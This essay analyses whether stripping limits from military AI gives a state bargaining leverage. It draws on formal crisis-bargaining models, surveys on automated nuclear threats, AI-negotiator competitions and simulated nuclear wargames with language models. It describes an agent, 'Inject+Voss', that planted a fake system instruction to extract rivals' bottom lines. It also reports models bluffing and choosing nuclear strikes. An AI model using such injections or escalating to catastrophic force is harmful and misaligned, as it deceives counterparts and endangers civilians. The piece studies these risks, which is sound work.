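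The gain of 0.09 also depends on how hard the limit is to lift. If A would want the option in a war, B may expect A to drop the limit on the first day and already bargain as if it were gone. A would then gain nothing by lifting it early. B has little reason to count on rules of engagement, which commanders can loosen quickly. A vendor's usage policy, or a refusal trained into a model whose weights the military doesn't hold, could take weeks of negotiation or retraining to change. In theory, then, the limits worth removing in advance are those that somebody other than the military controls.

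A has less to prove here than it would with aggressive preferences, because B doesn't need to know what the AI values. B must believe that A has the option, which A can demonstrate in an exercise, and that A would want to use it. To judge whether A would want to, B must estimate how serious the legal and diplomatic consequences would be for A, and A has a reason to understate them.

### Limits that an enemy can exploit

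An enemy that knows about a limit can use it for protection. A commentary for an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable lists explanations for why the United States struggles to coerce weak states. One, taken from Byman and Waxman, is that these states hamper military operations by putting civilians in danger.

Suppose A's AI may never attack where civilians are present, and B parks its missile launchers beside apartment buildings. If that lowers A's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.42, the settlement range falls to between 0.22 and 0.62, and A gets 0.42. If A lifts the limit, it can attack the launchers and restore its even odds, but suppose the civilian deaths raise its cost of war by 0.05. War is then worth 0.25 to A, compared with 0.22 under the limit, so the threat to lift it is credible and A gets 0.475. B's gain from using human shields falls from 0.08 to 0.025. B keeps some of the gain because A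 still loses support abroad over the deaths, and an enemy may use shields for that reason.

Limits in software may be easier to exploit than a soldier's restraint, because every copy of the software applies them the same way. An enemy that learned how Arkin's ethical governor treats cemeteries, for example, could hold its planning meetings in one. The governor's limit on collateral damage, which varies with the target's importance, would give the enemy less protection.

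A state can therefore make a limit harder to exploit without abolishing it, by letting it depend on what is at stake or by sending doubtful cases to an officer. But a flexible limit is easy to stretch, as with the necessity ratings in Arkin's design. The case for removal is strongest where an enemy is already relying on a rigid limit for protection and no flexible version would work.

### Limits that strengthen a bargainer

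Some limits help the state they bind. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. If the seller can see the bet, he has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Similarly, if a law limits what American negotiators can offer and Congress won't be back in time to change it, they can show their foreign counterparts that they have no room to concede.

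If such a law forbids A from accepting less than 0.60, the settlement range in the model runs from 0.60 to 0.70 and A gets 0.65. An AI that mildly enjoys fighting, with a felt cost of −0.1, would get A the same share. But anyone can read a law, and a law doesn't give A's AI a motive to attack after B has conceded. The main danger is still that the demand is set too high, since a law that required 0.71 would leave no possible deal. Schelling warned that tactics like this can fix a position beyond what the other side is able to concede. He also considered a buyer and a seller who each mail a binding offer. If the letters cross and the prices don't match, there is no sale.

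Most limits on military AI, however, forbid the use of force, not concessions, so they don't help A in this way. They can still protect it from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock, and bank vaults with time locks. Threatening someone who can't open the truck or vault is pointless. Similarly, an enemy gains little by blackmailing a drone operator who can't release a weapon without a second person's approval. If the military removes that requirement to save time, the operator becomes worth blackmailing.

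### Promises not to attack

A threat gives B a reason to concede only if B expects to be spared afterwards. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) finds that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. It attributes much of this poor record to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of restraint less believable. During the 2003 talks over Libya's nuclear program, the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein made American threats more believable, and Muammar Qaddafi responded by demanding assurances. He eventually got them and gave up the program. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped to topple him.

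In the model, fighting is worth 0.15 to B once A's limit is lifted. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's unrestrained AI will attack even after B concedes, and that such an attack would leave B with nothing. B will then refuse any deal that leaves it less than 0.30, because it has only a 50% chance of keeping its share. The bargaining range shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.70, and A gets 0.515, losing nearly all of the gain from lifting the limit. If B puts the chance of an attack above about 55%, A does worse than it did with the limit in place.

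*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested the idea on 1,028 Americans. In its scenario, China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers varied which side was militarily stronger and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed for more. Respondents found a stronger China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable. When China had kept the earlier deal, respondents were about 13% less willing to resist and found its threats no less believable.

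This is some evidence that a record of restraint is useful in a negotiation, though the respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and no AI was involved. On balance, they were still less willing to resist the stronger China, so the evidence doesn't show that power backfires.

Military AI could make the problem worse. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that autonomy and speed may each make threats more credible but can also undermine reassurance. B has less reason to concede if A can't call off an attack in time, or if B suspects that it can't. A human approval requirement that B knows about would help reassure B, and lifting the requirement would remove that reassurance.

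The value of such a promise depends on how close the two sides are to war. In the formal model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful because they can secure a better deal within the settlement range, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A state without credible limits might lose little in a minor trade dispute but could lose a lot in a crisis.

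### The fear of being struck first

Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

In the model, let A win with probability pf if it attacks first and ps if B does. A keeps to a deal only if its share is above pf − cA, and B only if A's share is below ps + cB. The width of the range is therefore

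cA + cB − (pf − ps).

With the starting costs of 0.2 each, suppose A wins 60% of the time if it strikes first and 40% of the time if it strikes second. The range is 0.20 wide, half its original width. At 70% and 30%, it shrinks to zero. Both states would still prefer some deals to war, but no deal would stop both from attacking.

Lifting A's limit added 0.12 to the combined cost of war and so widened the settlement range by 0.12. But some limits, such as human approval, also slow an attack down. If removing such a limit raises the first-strike advantage by more than 0.12, the range becomes narrower. Aggressive preferences leave even less margin. If two AIs feel no cost of war, any first-strike advantage rules out a deal that both will keep.

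Several recent papers predict that AI will increase that advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems and even nuclear weapons especially quickly, so every nuclear power would have to assume a greater risk of losing its forces.

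Removing some safeguards could also help deter a first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles already leave less time to respond to a nuclear first strike, and that automation could make warning systems less likely to miss an attack. If A's forces could always retaliate, B would gain less by striking first. This is the logic behind Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons quickly and automatically. So although removing human approval from attack would inflame a crisis, removing it from retaliation might calm one, but only if the system never retaliates against an attack that hasn't happened.

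Theorists also disagree about how often first-strike fears cause wars by themselves. Fearon doubts that they often do, since European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first but had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thinks it more plausible that such fears narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. Schelling had suggested that two sides could frighten each other into attacking, each expecting the other to strike out of fear of being struck. Robert Powell replied in 1989 that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. But Powell (2006) counts first-strike advantages among the commitment problems in which large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

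A planned removal of limits may itself be such a shift. With both changes in place and the costly option available, B gets only 0.30 of the prize, which is exactly what war is worth to B before A makes the changes. If A planned to build an even harsher AI, B might prefer to fight before it was finished. A could offer concessions in the meantime, but would struggle to promise credibly not to use its new leverage later. Fearon considers this motive for preventive war more common in history than the fear of being struck first.

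Wargames described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offer a little evidence against the most alarming predictions. The Washington think tank held them in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. Some knew how advanced their nuclear-armed rival's AI was and others didn't. In the opening crisis, the two groups chose similar mixtures of diplomatic, economic and military responses, with no statistically significant difference. But with so few players, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the games varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not the limits on it. Players who didn't know the rival's capabilities also wanted more diplomatic contact. CSIS still warned that blinding an adversary's networks could set off an automated response like Dead Hand.

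### Does hurting civilians work?

The options that states most often rule out are attacks that harm civilians. In the simple model, A never gains from an attack that only hurts B, because the war is a single gamble that ends the dispute. But real states bomb cities during wars, hoping to make the enemy settle. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* explains the reasoning behind this. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength, whereas the power to hurt works through the enemy's wants and fears. Suffering on one side also doesn't cancel suffering on the other, the way opposing armies can cancel each other out.

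Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, concluded that air power coerces much better by attacking the enemy's military strategy than by attacking its economy, people or leaders. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2022), Pape described the book's evidence as 40 cases from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991, and judged the punishment of civilians "rarely, if ever, effective".

Pape's best comparison comes from Vietnam. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop North Vietnam's support for the insurgency in the South. In 1972 the bombing killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, yet it helped bring the North to the negotiating table. The difference was that the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop together. The closest thing to an exception is Kosovo in 1999, where NATO bombs killed about 500 Serb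 civilians and Serbia gave up the province, but Pape thinks the threat of a ground invasion is the more likely explanation.

Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) reached a similar result through a statistical study of every attempt at coercion through air power from 1917 to 1999. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target was more vulnerable militarily, but its civilians' vulnerability made no difference. Of 53 attempts, 19 succeeded, according to the passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

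States may bomb civilians mainly when other methods have failed. If so, these failures come from unusually hard cases and make the tactic look less effective than it is. A critique from Air University objects that Pape judged air operations in isolation from the land and sea campaigns around them, and notes that Germany and Japan surrendered only after decisive defeats. This makes it less clear how much air power contributed to any success, and it doesn't support bombing civilians.

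Bartusevičius, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2023) surveyed Ukrainians in March and April 2022 and found the effect stated in their paper's title, *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance*. Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Red lines versus negotiables*, found that in July 2022 people who had come under gunfire, fled to shelters or seen injuries were in some cases more open to concessions. By their May 2023 survey, support for a negotiated settlement had fallen, especially among those who had lost friends or relatives. Kyzym, in *Bombing to Lose*, combined 14 rounds of national surveys with the locations of airstrikes on civilian infrastructure. He compared people interviewed just before and just after a strike and found tentative evidence that strikes reduced support for giving up territory.

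These results concern attitudes rather than government decisions, and Schelling's theory would predict the early softening that Getmansky and colleagues found. Still, the results give little support for expecting quick concessions from hurting civilians. If the extra damage to B gave A no leverage, lifting the limit in the main example would bring A 0.54 instead of 0.59, and all of A's gain would come from its better odds of winning, as in Pape's account.

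Pape makes an exception for nuclear weapons. Their damage is so great that even a small chance of their use can produce pressure for concessions, so the threat doesn't have to be fully credible. He expects the side that cares more about the dispute to prevail, often by restoring the status quo. An AI free to start a nuclear war might therefore give a state real leverage, but a single failure would do far more harm than the whole prize is worth.

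For conventional war, the evidence suggests that removing limits that protect civilians gives a state little extra leverage, except where an enemy uses civilians as shields. Removing limits on quick strikes against the enemy's forces may give it more, but it also makes the enemy fear a first strike.

The table below compares the two changes, each made separately. In the first, an AI that assigns no cost to war keeps its limits. In the second, A keeps its own goals but lifts a limit, and using the option this opens raises A's cost to 0.22 unless the table lists another figure.

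| | Aggressive preferences | Removed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in the model | The cost of war that the AI feels | A's odds of winning and both states' true costs |
| Threats that become credible | Some that the state would regret carrying out | Only those the state would want to carry out |
| What B has to believe | The AI has these preferences and nobody will override it | A has the option and would gain by using it |
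| A's share (0.50 before) | 0.60 | 0.59, or 0.50 if using the option raises A's cost to 0.30 |
| Width of the settlement range (0.40 before) | 0.20 | 0.52, minus any added first-strike advantage |
| What war is worth to A (0.30 before) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| If both states do it | 0.50 each, with only one possible deal | 0.50 each, but only 0.18 each if they fight |
| After B has conceded | An AI that enjoys fighting may attack anyway | A has no wish to attack, but B may not believe it |

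## Experiments on how people respond to harsh or automated delegates

Bargaining theory predicts that people will concede more when the other side's delegate is sure to carry out its threats. Researchers have no historical cases of automated nuclear blackmail to check this against, so they have tested parts of the argument in experiments with members of the public, legislators and AI negotiators. Some experiments varied who makes the decision, and others varied the agent's character. None compared an AI with aggressive preferences to one whose safeguards had been removed.

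### Nuclear threats with and without a human

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on automated threats, using survey experiments. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

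The researchers varied only human control. Putin's demand and weapons stay the same, and nothing in the text suggests that the AI likes war or might hit targets that Putin would spare. But removing the human also removes the human's reluctance. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a computer doesn't consider the harm of nuclear war unless someone programs it to. In bargaining terms, the system resembles a delegate who gives that harm no weight. An AI that shared Putin's goals and needed nobody's approval could still decide not to launch.

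Researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. The last two rounds used milder wording, which omitted the statement that a computer would have the final say. The MPs read both versions of the threat in random order because there were too few of them to split into groups. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

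| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a launch if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | About 39% for both |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a launch by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first round, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. Even so, more than 40% supported crossing it in each version. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is partly because Britain has a treaty obligation to defend Estonia, and partly because some respondents thought Russia was bluffing.

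The MPs' answers are harder to reconcile with the theory. In theory, an automated threat works because the target finds it more believable, yet the MPs found the two threats equally believable and were still less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of that judgment when the system was unfamiliar, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Either effect could give a state leverage, but neither is the commitment effect that Schelling described. The result could also be due to chance, since the sample was small and only one of the three outcomes tested showed a significant difference.

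Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the public's fear of accidents could make a target more likely to back down, but backing down helps only if it makes the target safer. In the first round, automation raised the estimated chance of a launch by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it didn't. Automation therefore didn't increase the added risk of crossing the line, and on those averages respondents had no new reason to concede. Those who did become more cautious may have expected Russia to switch the system off once the crisis ended, or they may have found the scenario more frightening.

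An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports on a vaguer threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. The two explicit threats, one automated and one under Putin's control, were both more believable and more effective than the vague one. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favor higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. This backlash was not significantly stronger than the backlash to the explicit threat under Putin's control. Most of it therefore seems to come from threatening nuclear war at all, though opinions of Russia were already so low that they had little room to fall.

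In practice, nuclear blackmail has a poor record. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but the attempt failed. Sechser and Fuhrmann think such threats fail because nobody believes them, and automation is supposed to make them believable.

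In the survey, though, intelligence agencies had already confirmed that the system was on, which is the hardest part to establish. A real government would have to judge that for itself, and it has good theoretical reasons to doubt what an adversary says about a delegate it can't inspect. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a claim could raise the target's fear of a launch even if the target only partly believed it. They leave the effect of such doubts to future research.

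### Dominant and warm AI negotiators

A competition run from MIT varied the agents' characters instead. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran about 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A preliminary round covered the sale of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained with one another over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract.

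A larger model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on dominance (being forceful and pushing for one's own interests) and warmth (being friendly and understanding). An agent could score high on both. Dominance is the competition's closest measure of aggressive preferences, but it measures how hard an agent pushed, not whether it enjoyed seeing talks fail. The competition didn't involve human approval or test the effect of removing limits.

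Dominance brought agents small gains in the chair sale and the job negotiation, but no significant gain in the table sale or the rental contract. In the chair sale, an agent whose dominance score was 50 points higher got about $4 more from each deal. The average across all negotiations, counting failed ones as zero, was about $28. Facing a dominant counterpart reduced an agent's gains by the same amount, so dominance transferred money from one side to the other, as in the model of the divided prize. In the job negotiation, the same difference in dominance brought an agent about 28 more points per deal, compared with about 2,100 points from a typical deal.

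The effect of dominance on the number of deals is less clear. Roughly a third of the negotiations in the final round failed. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominance raised the risk of failure, but in their main analysis an agent's own dominance didn't significantly predict whether it reached a deal in any of the four exercises. Their evidence is mostly indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations ended without a deal more often. In a further analysis of the table sale, a deal was also less likely when the counterpart was more dominant.

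An agent that failed to reach a deal in the job negotiation got only 500 points, so losing just over one more deal in every hundred negotiations would have cancelled the 28-point gain. In the model of the divided prize, it would take far more failed talks to cancel the gain from harshness, because that gain was assumed to be much larger.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one of the most extreme negotiating agents, "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to gain anything. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get as much as it could out of the deal. It reached deals, did well for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

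Warm agents generally did better because they reached more deals. In the rental negotiation, an agent that scored 50 points higher on warmth earned about 226 more points on average, even though it got about 90 fewer from each deal. The average for all agents was about 1,900 points. But these are correlations, since the designers chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

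The competition didn't test Schelling's kind of commitment. Agents couldn't read each other's instructions, so a harsh agent had no way to prove in advance that it would refuse a low offer. Agents also lost little by walking away. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table however badly the other behaves. A small country facing invasion might be in that position. A dominant agent could then win more than it did in the chair sale, but a failed negotiation could also lead to war.

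Another agent, "Inject+Voss", came closer to showing what an AI can gain by using tactics that a limit might forbid. It sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and promising that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. The trick made it one of the best agents at getting value for itself, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. A rule against deception would have stopped the trick without making the agent any less eager to win. The trick also shows that an adversary might get a language model acting as a delegate to reveal the worst deal it would accept.

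Vaccaro and colleagues followed 157 designers from the preliminary round to the final. In the preliminary round, warmth predicted higher earnings and dominance did not. Yet after seeing how their agents had performed, the designers on average made them less warm and more dominant. Governments could make the same mistake and choose a harsh AI because harshness seems like an advantage.

### How people treat an AI opponent

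People can also become less cooperative when an AI makes the other side's decision. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played five standard economic games, including games of trust and cooperation. An AI sometimes decided for the other player, either because that player had chosen to delegate or because of a random draw. Participants facing the AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games. Like the nuclear survey, this study tested the effect of who made the decision, not the effect of the AI's goals or limits.

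*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports an experiment in which 400 Americans played a trust game with either a person or an AI. The researchers varied how warm and how competent the partner seemed, and found that people trusted an AI less when it seemed cold. An AI built to look merciless could therefore worsen the assurance dilemma by making it harder for a state to believe that it will be spared if it concedes.

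These reactions also depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with people, while the Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people. A state that tested reactions to its AI only among its own citizens could misjudge how a foreign government would react.

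### Training an AI by turning down money

People may also unintentionally make an AI harsher through the examples they give it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

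Each of the five experiments had about 200 to 300 participants and involved sums of $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. People who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything.

The experiment varied what people believed their choices would be used for, not an AI's values, its limits or the human control over it. An AI that learned to copy those choices would refuse a bad deal more readily than the same people do when playing only for themselves. Similarly, if a military trained an AI on officers' decisions in exercises, and the officers wanted to teach it resolve, it might learn to take risks that they would avoid in a real crisis.

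But the participants thought they were training the AI that makes offers, and by rejecting unfair offers they could teach it to make fairer ones, so they weren't trying to make it harsh. An earlier paper by Treiman, Ho and Kool describes this motive in its title, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. By the same reasoning, officers who worried about an AI's judgment might show it more restraint than they would use themselves. The experiments support the narrower point that people change their behavior to teach an AI what they want it to learn, so its training data may not show how they would normally decide.

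### From a questionnaire to a crisis

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. In the trust game, the bonus was at most about 25 pence. An MP who tells a pollster that Britain should defy a nuclear threat doesn't endanger anyone by answering. People who refuse a dollar on principle might still give in to an ultimatum if refusing meant war, and we can't tell from small sums how the willingness to resist changes as the stakes grow.

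Few of the participants were the kind of people who would make the decision, and Samotin (2026) notes that evidence on how militaries interact with AI remains limited. Ordinary citizens may still be a reasonable guide in some respects. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which political elites and the public generally reacted similarly. But other studies have found large gaps between the two groups in support for using nuclear weapons, and the MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's own study differed from the public on the credibility of the threat and the risk of an accident. Public opinion can also affect leaders. In another experiment that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favored it.

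A survey also fixes the adversary's move and records each respondent's individual reaction. In a real crisis, ministers would argue with each other and their military advisers, ask allies for help and look for ways to talk to Moscow. They might try to disable the automated system or build one of their own. The survey can't show whether Putin would turn on such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz think leaders may be reluctant to do so because they would give up personal control over the start of a nuclear war.

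The most important limitation of these experiments is that they measure the benefits of a harsh delegate much better than its harms. Researchers can count how many people say they would back down, but they can't observe the consequences when the other side refuses. The survey ends before any missile launch, and an AI that fails to sell a chair loses little because it can move on to its next customer.

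## Simulated crises: does escalation come from goals or from missing limits?

Researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises, where a conflict can continue into nuclear war without hurting anyone, and recorded what the models did. The models often escalated. Their goals may have put more weight on winning, or less on avoiding the harm of war, than a real government would. Or their goals may have been reasonable, but nothing in the simulation ruled out the worst actions. A military that wanted an AI less prone to escalation would need to know which of these was the cause.

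### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made headlines with a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

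On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. The announcement and the move didn't have to match, so Payne could measure bluffing. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a model reached the nuclear options, its choice had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

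At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne's count may be slightly too high, because it includes every action ranked above a tactical strike, two of which are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme.

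Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating move they made was to return to the pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

Threats mostly failed to make opponents back down. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often didn't follow through, so bargaining theory would predict its poor results. But Claude made only 34 and backed them up more reliably, and its opponents still de-escalated after just 29% of them. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and they had reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Jackson and Morelli's model predicts a similar outcome when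 two leaders are both strongly biased toward war.

In nine of the games, the models knew of no time limit except a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The deadlines reversed the ranking of the models. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
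| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely against it. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game, often against an opponent that had just predicted it would hold back.

### What counted as winning

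Payne's scoring favored escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead ended the game. A model that conceded would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. Neither the score nor the victory conditions counted civilian deaths.

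The instructions pushed in the same direction. The models read in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side that struck first would probably survive. They had to explain why their plan was the best strategy if it was milder than what they expected from their opponent, and why they accepted the risk if it matched or exceeded that.

These preferences count as aggressive here because no government values territory while caring nothing about its own cities. But every model had them in every game, and every model had all 30 actions available, with no rules of engagement. Payne's headline results therefore can't show how much of the escalation came from these preferences and how much came from missing limits.

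A deadline changes what happens if a model waits, but not its goals or available actions. Similarly, waiting became more dangerous in the border crisis when the neighbor's army marched on the capital. GPT-5.2's reversal shows how much the same system's behavior can change when holding back means certain defeat. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, and two of the four deadline scenarios also included a warning that the models' survival was at stake. The cleanest case is a contest over mineral rights, where nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there and reached the nuclear options each time. Payne also mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated even after reading that it had to strike first to survive.

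### Is it the goal or the training text?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from their own game. The two analysts work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own agendas and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

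Giving Red a new objective led to nuclear war, but giving it more weapons did not. That fits the case of the seized border post, where an AI with its state's own goals had no reason to strike a city even when it was free to. But adding a weapon isn't quite the same as removing a limit, since Red was already a nuclear power and apparently free to use what it had. League and Dawson also ran each version only a few times, and say that these runs can't settle where escalation comes from.

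Many governments would share Red's objective of settling a border dispute on their own terms, but they would also want to avoid a nuclear war. An order that mentions only the dispute leaves the AI to guess how much avoiding nuclear war matters. If it guesses too low, it behaves like the delegate that gives less weight to the harm of war than its state does. A state could therefore accidentally give its AI aggressive preferences by issuing an incomplete order.

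Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer a rival explanation based on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private meetings that never become training text. A model trained on the public record would then overestimate how ready real leaders are to use these weapons. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models but little evidence about how people would act.

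On this account, the aggressive preferences come from training and would exist whatever objective the model received. Training text can't fully explain the aggression if League and Dawson's players, presumably trained on the same text throughout, stayed peaceful until Red got its objective. The two explanations could also be combined, since an order to win may lead a model to draw on the literature about winning, which Panda and Reddie think is far richer than the literature on losing.

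League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in two ways: whether the players received goals or set their own, and whether they chose moves from a menu or wrote them freely. A menu that includes nuclear strikes may suggest them. League and Dawson can't say which difference explains the different results, so they propose an experiment that would vary both while using one fixed version of one model in one scenario. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different pattern of results, and they estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

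| Source of escalation | Given goals, menu | Given goals, free moves | Own goals, menu | Own goals, free moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation | Escalation |
| Goals set by the game | Escalation | Escalation | Restraint | Restraint |
| Menu of moves | Escalation | Restraint | Escalation | Restraint |

### One goal, nine models

A study of nine models shows that the assigned goal can't fully explain escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told each model to advise a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected it to win. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The game was in its last round, and a nuclear launch would eliminate the opponent and guarantee victory. The instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how well the model's side was doing and ran each version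 30 times. The table shows the share of runs in which each model launched when instructed in English.

| Model | Losing badly | Even | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

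All nine models had the same goal and the same options, so the differences must come from the models themselves. Opus launched only when the alternative was defeat, so it acted like the AI in the border crisis that had lost its limits but kept its state's goals. GPT-5.2 destroyed a country it had already beaten, so it acted like the AI whose goals had changed too. But this was a board game in which nobody died and launching was always the safest way to win, so a model that launched may only have been playing well.

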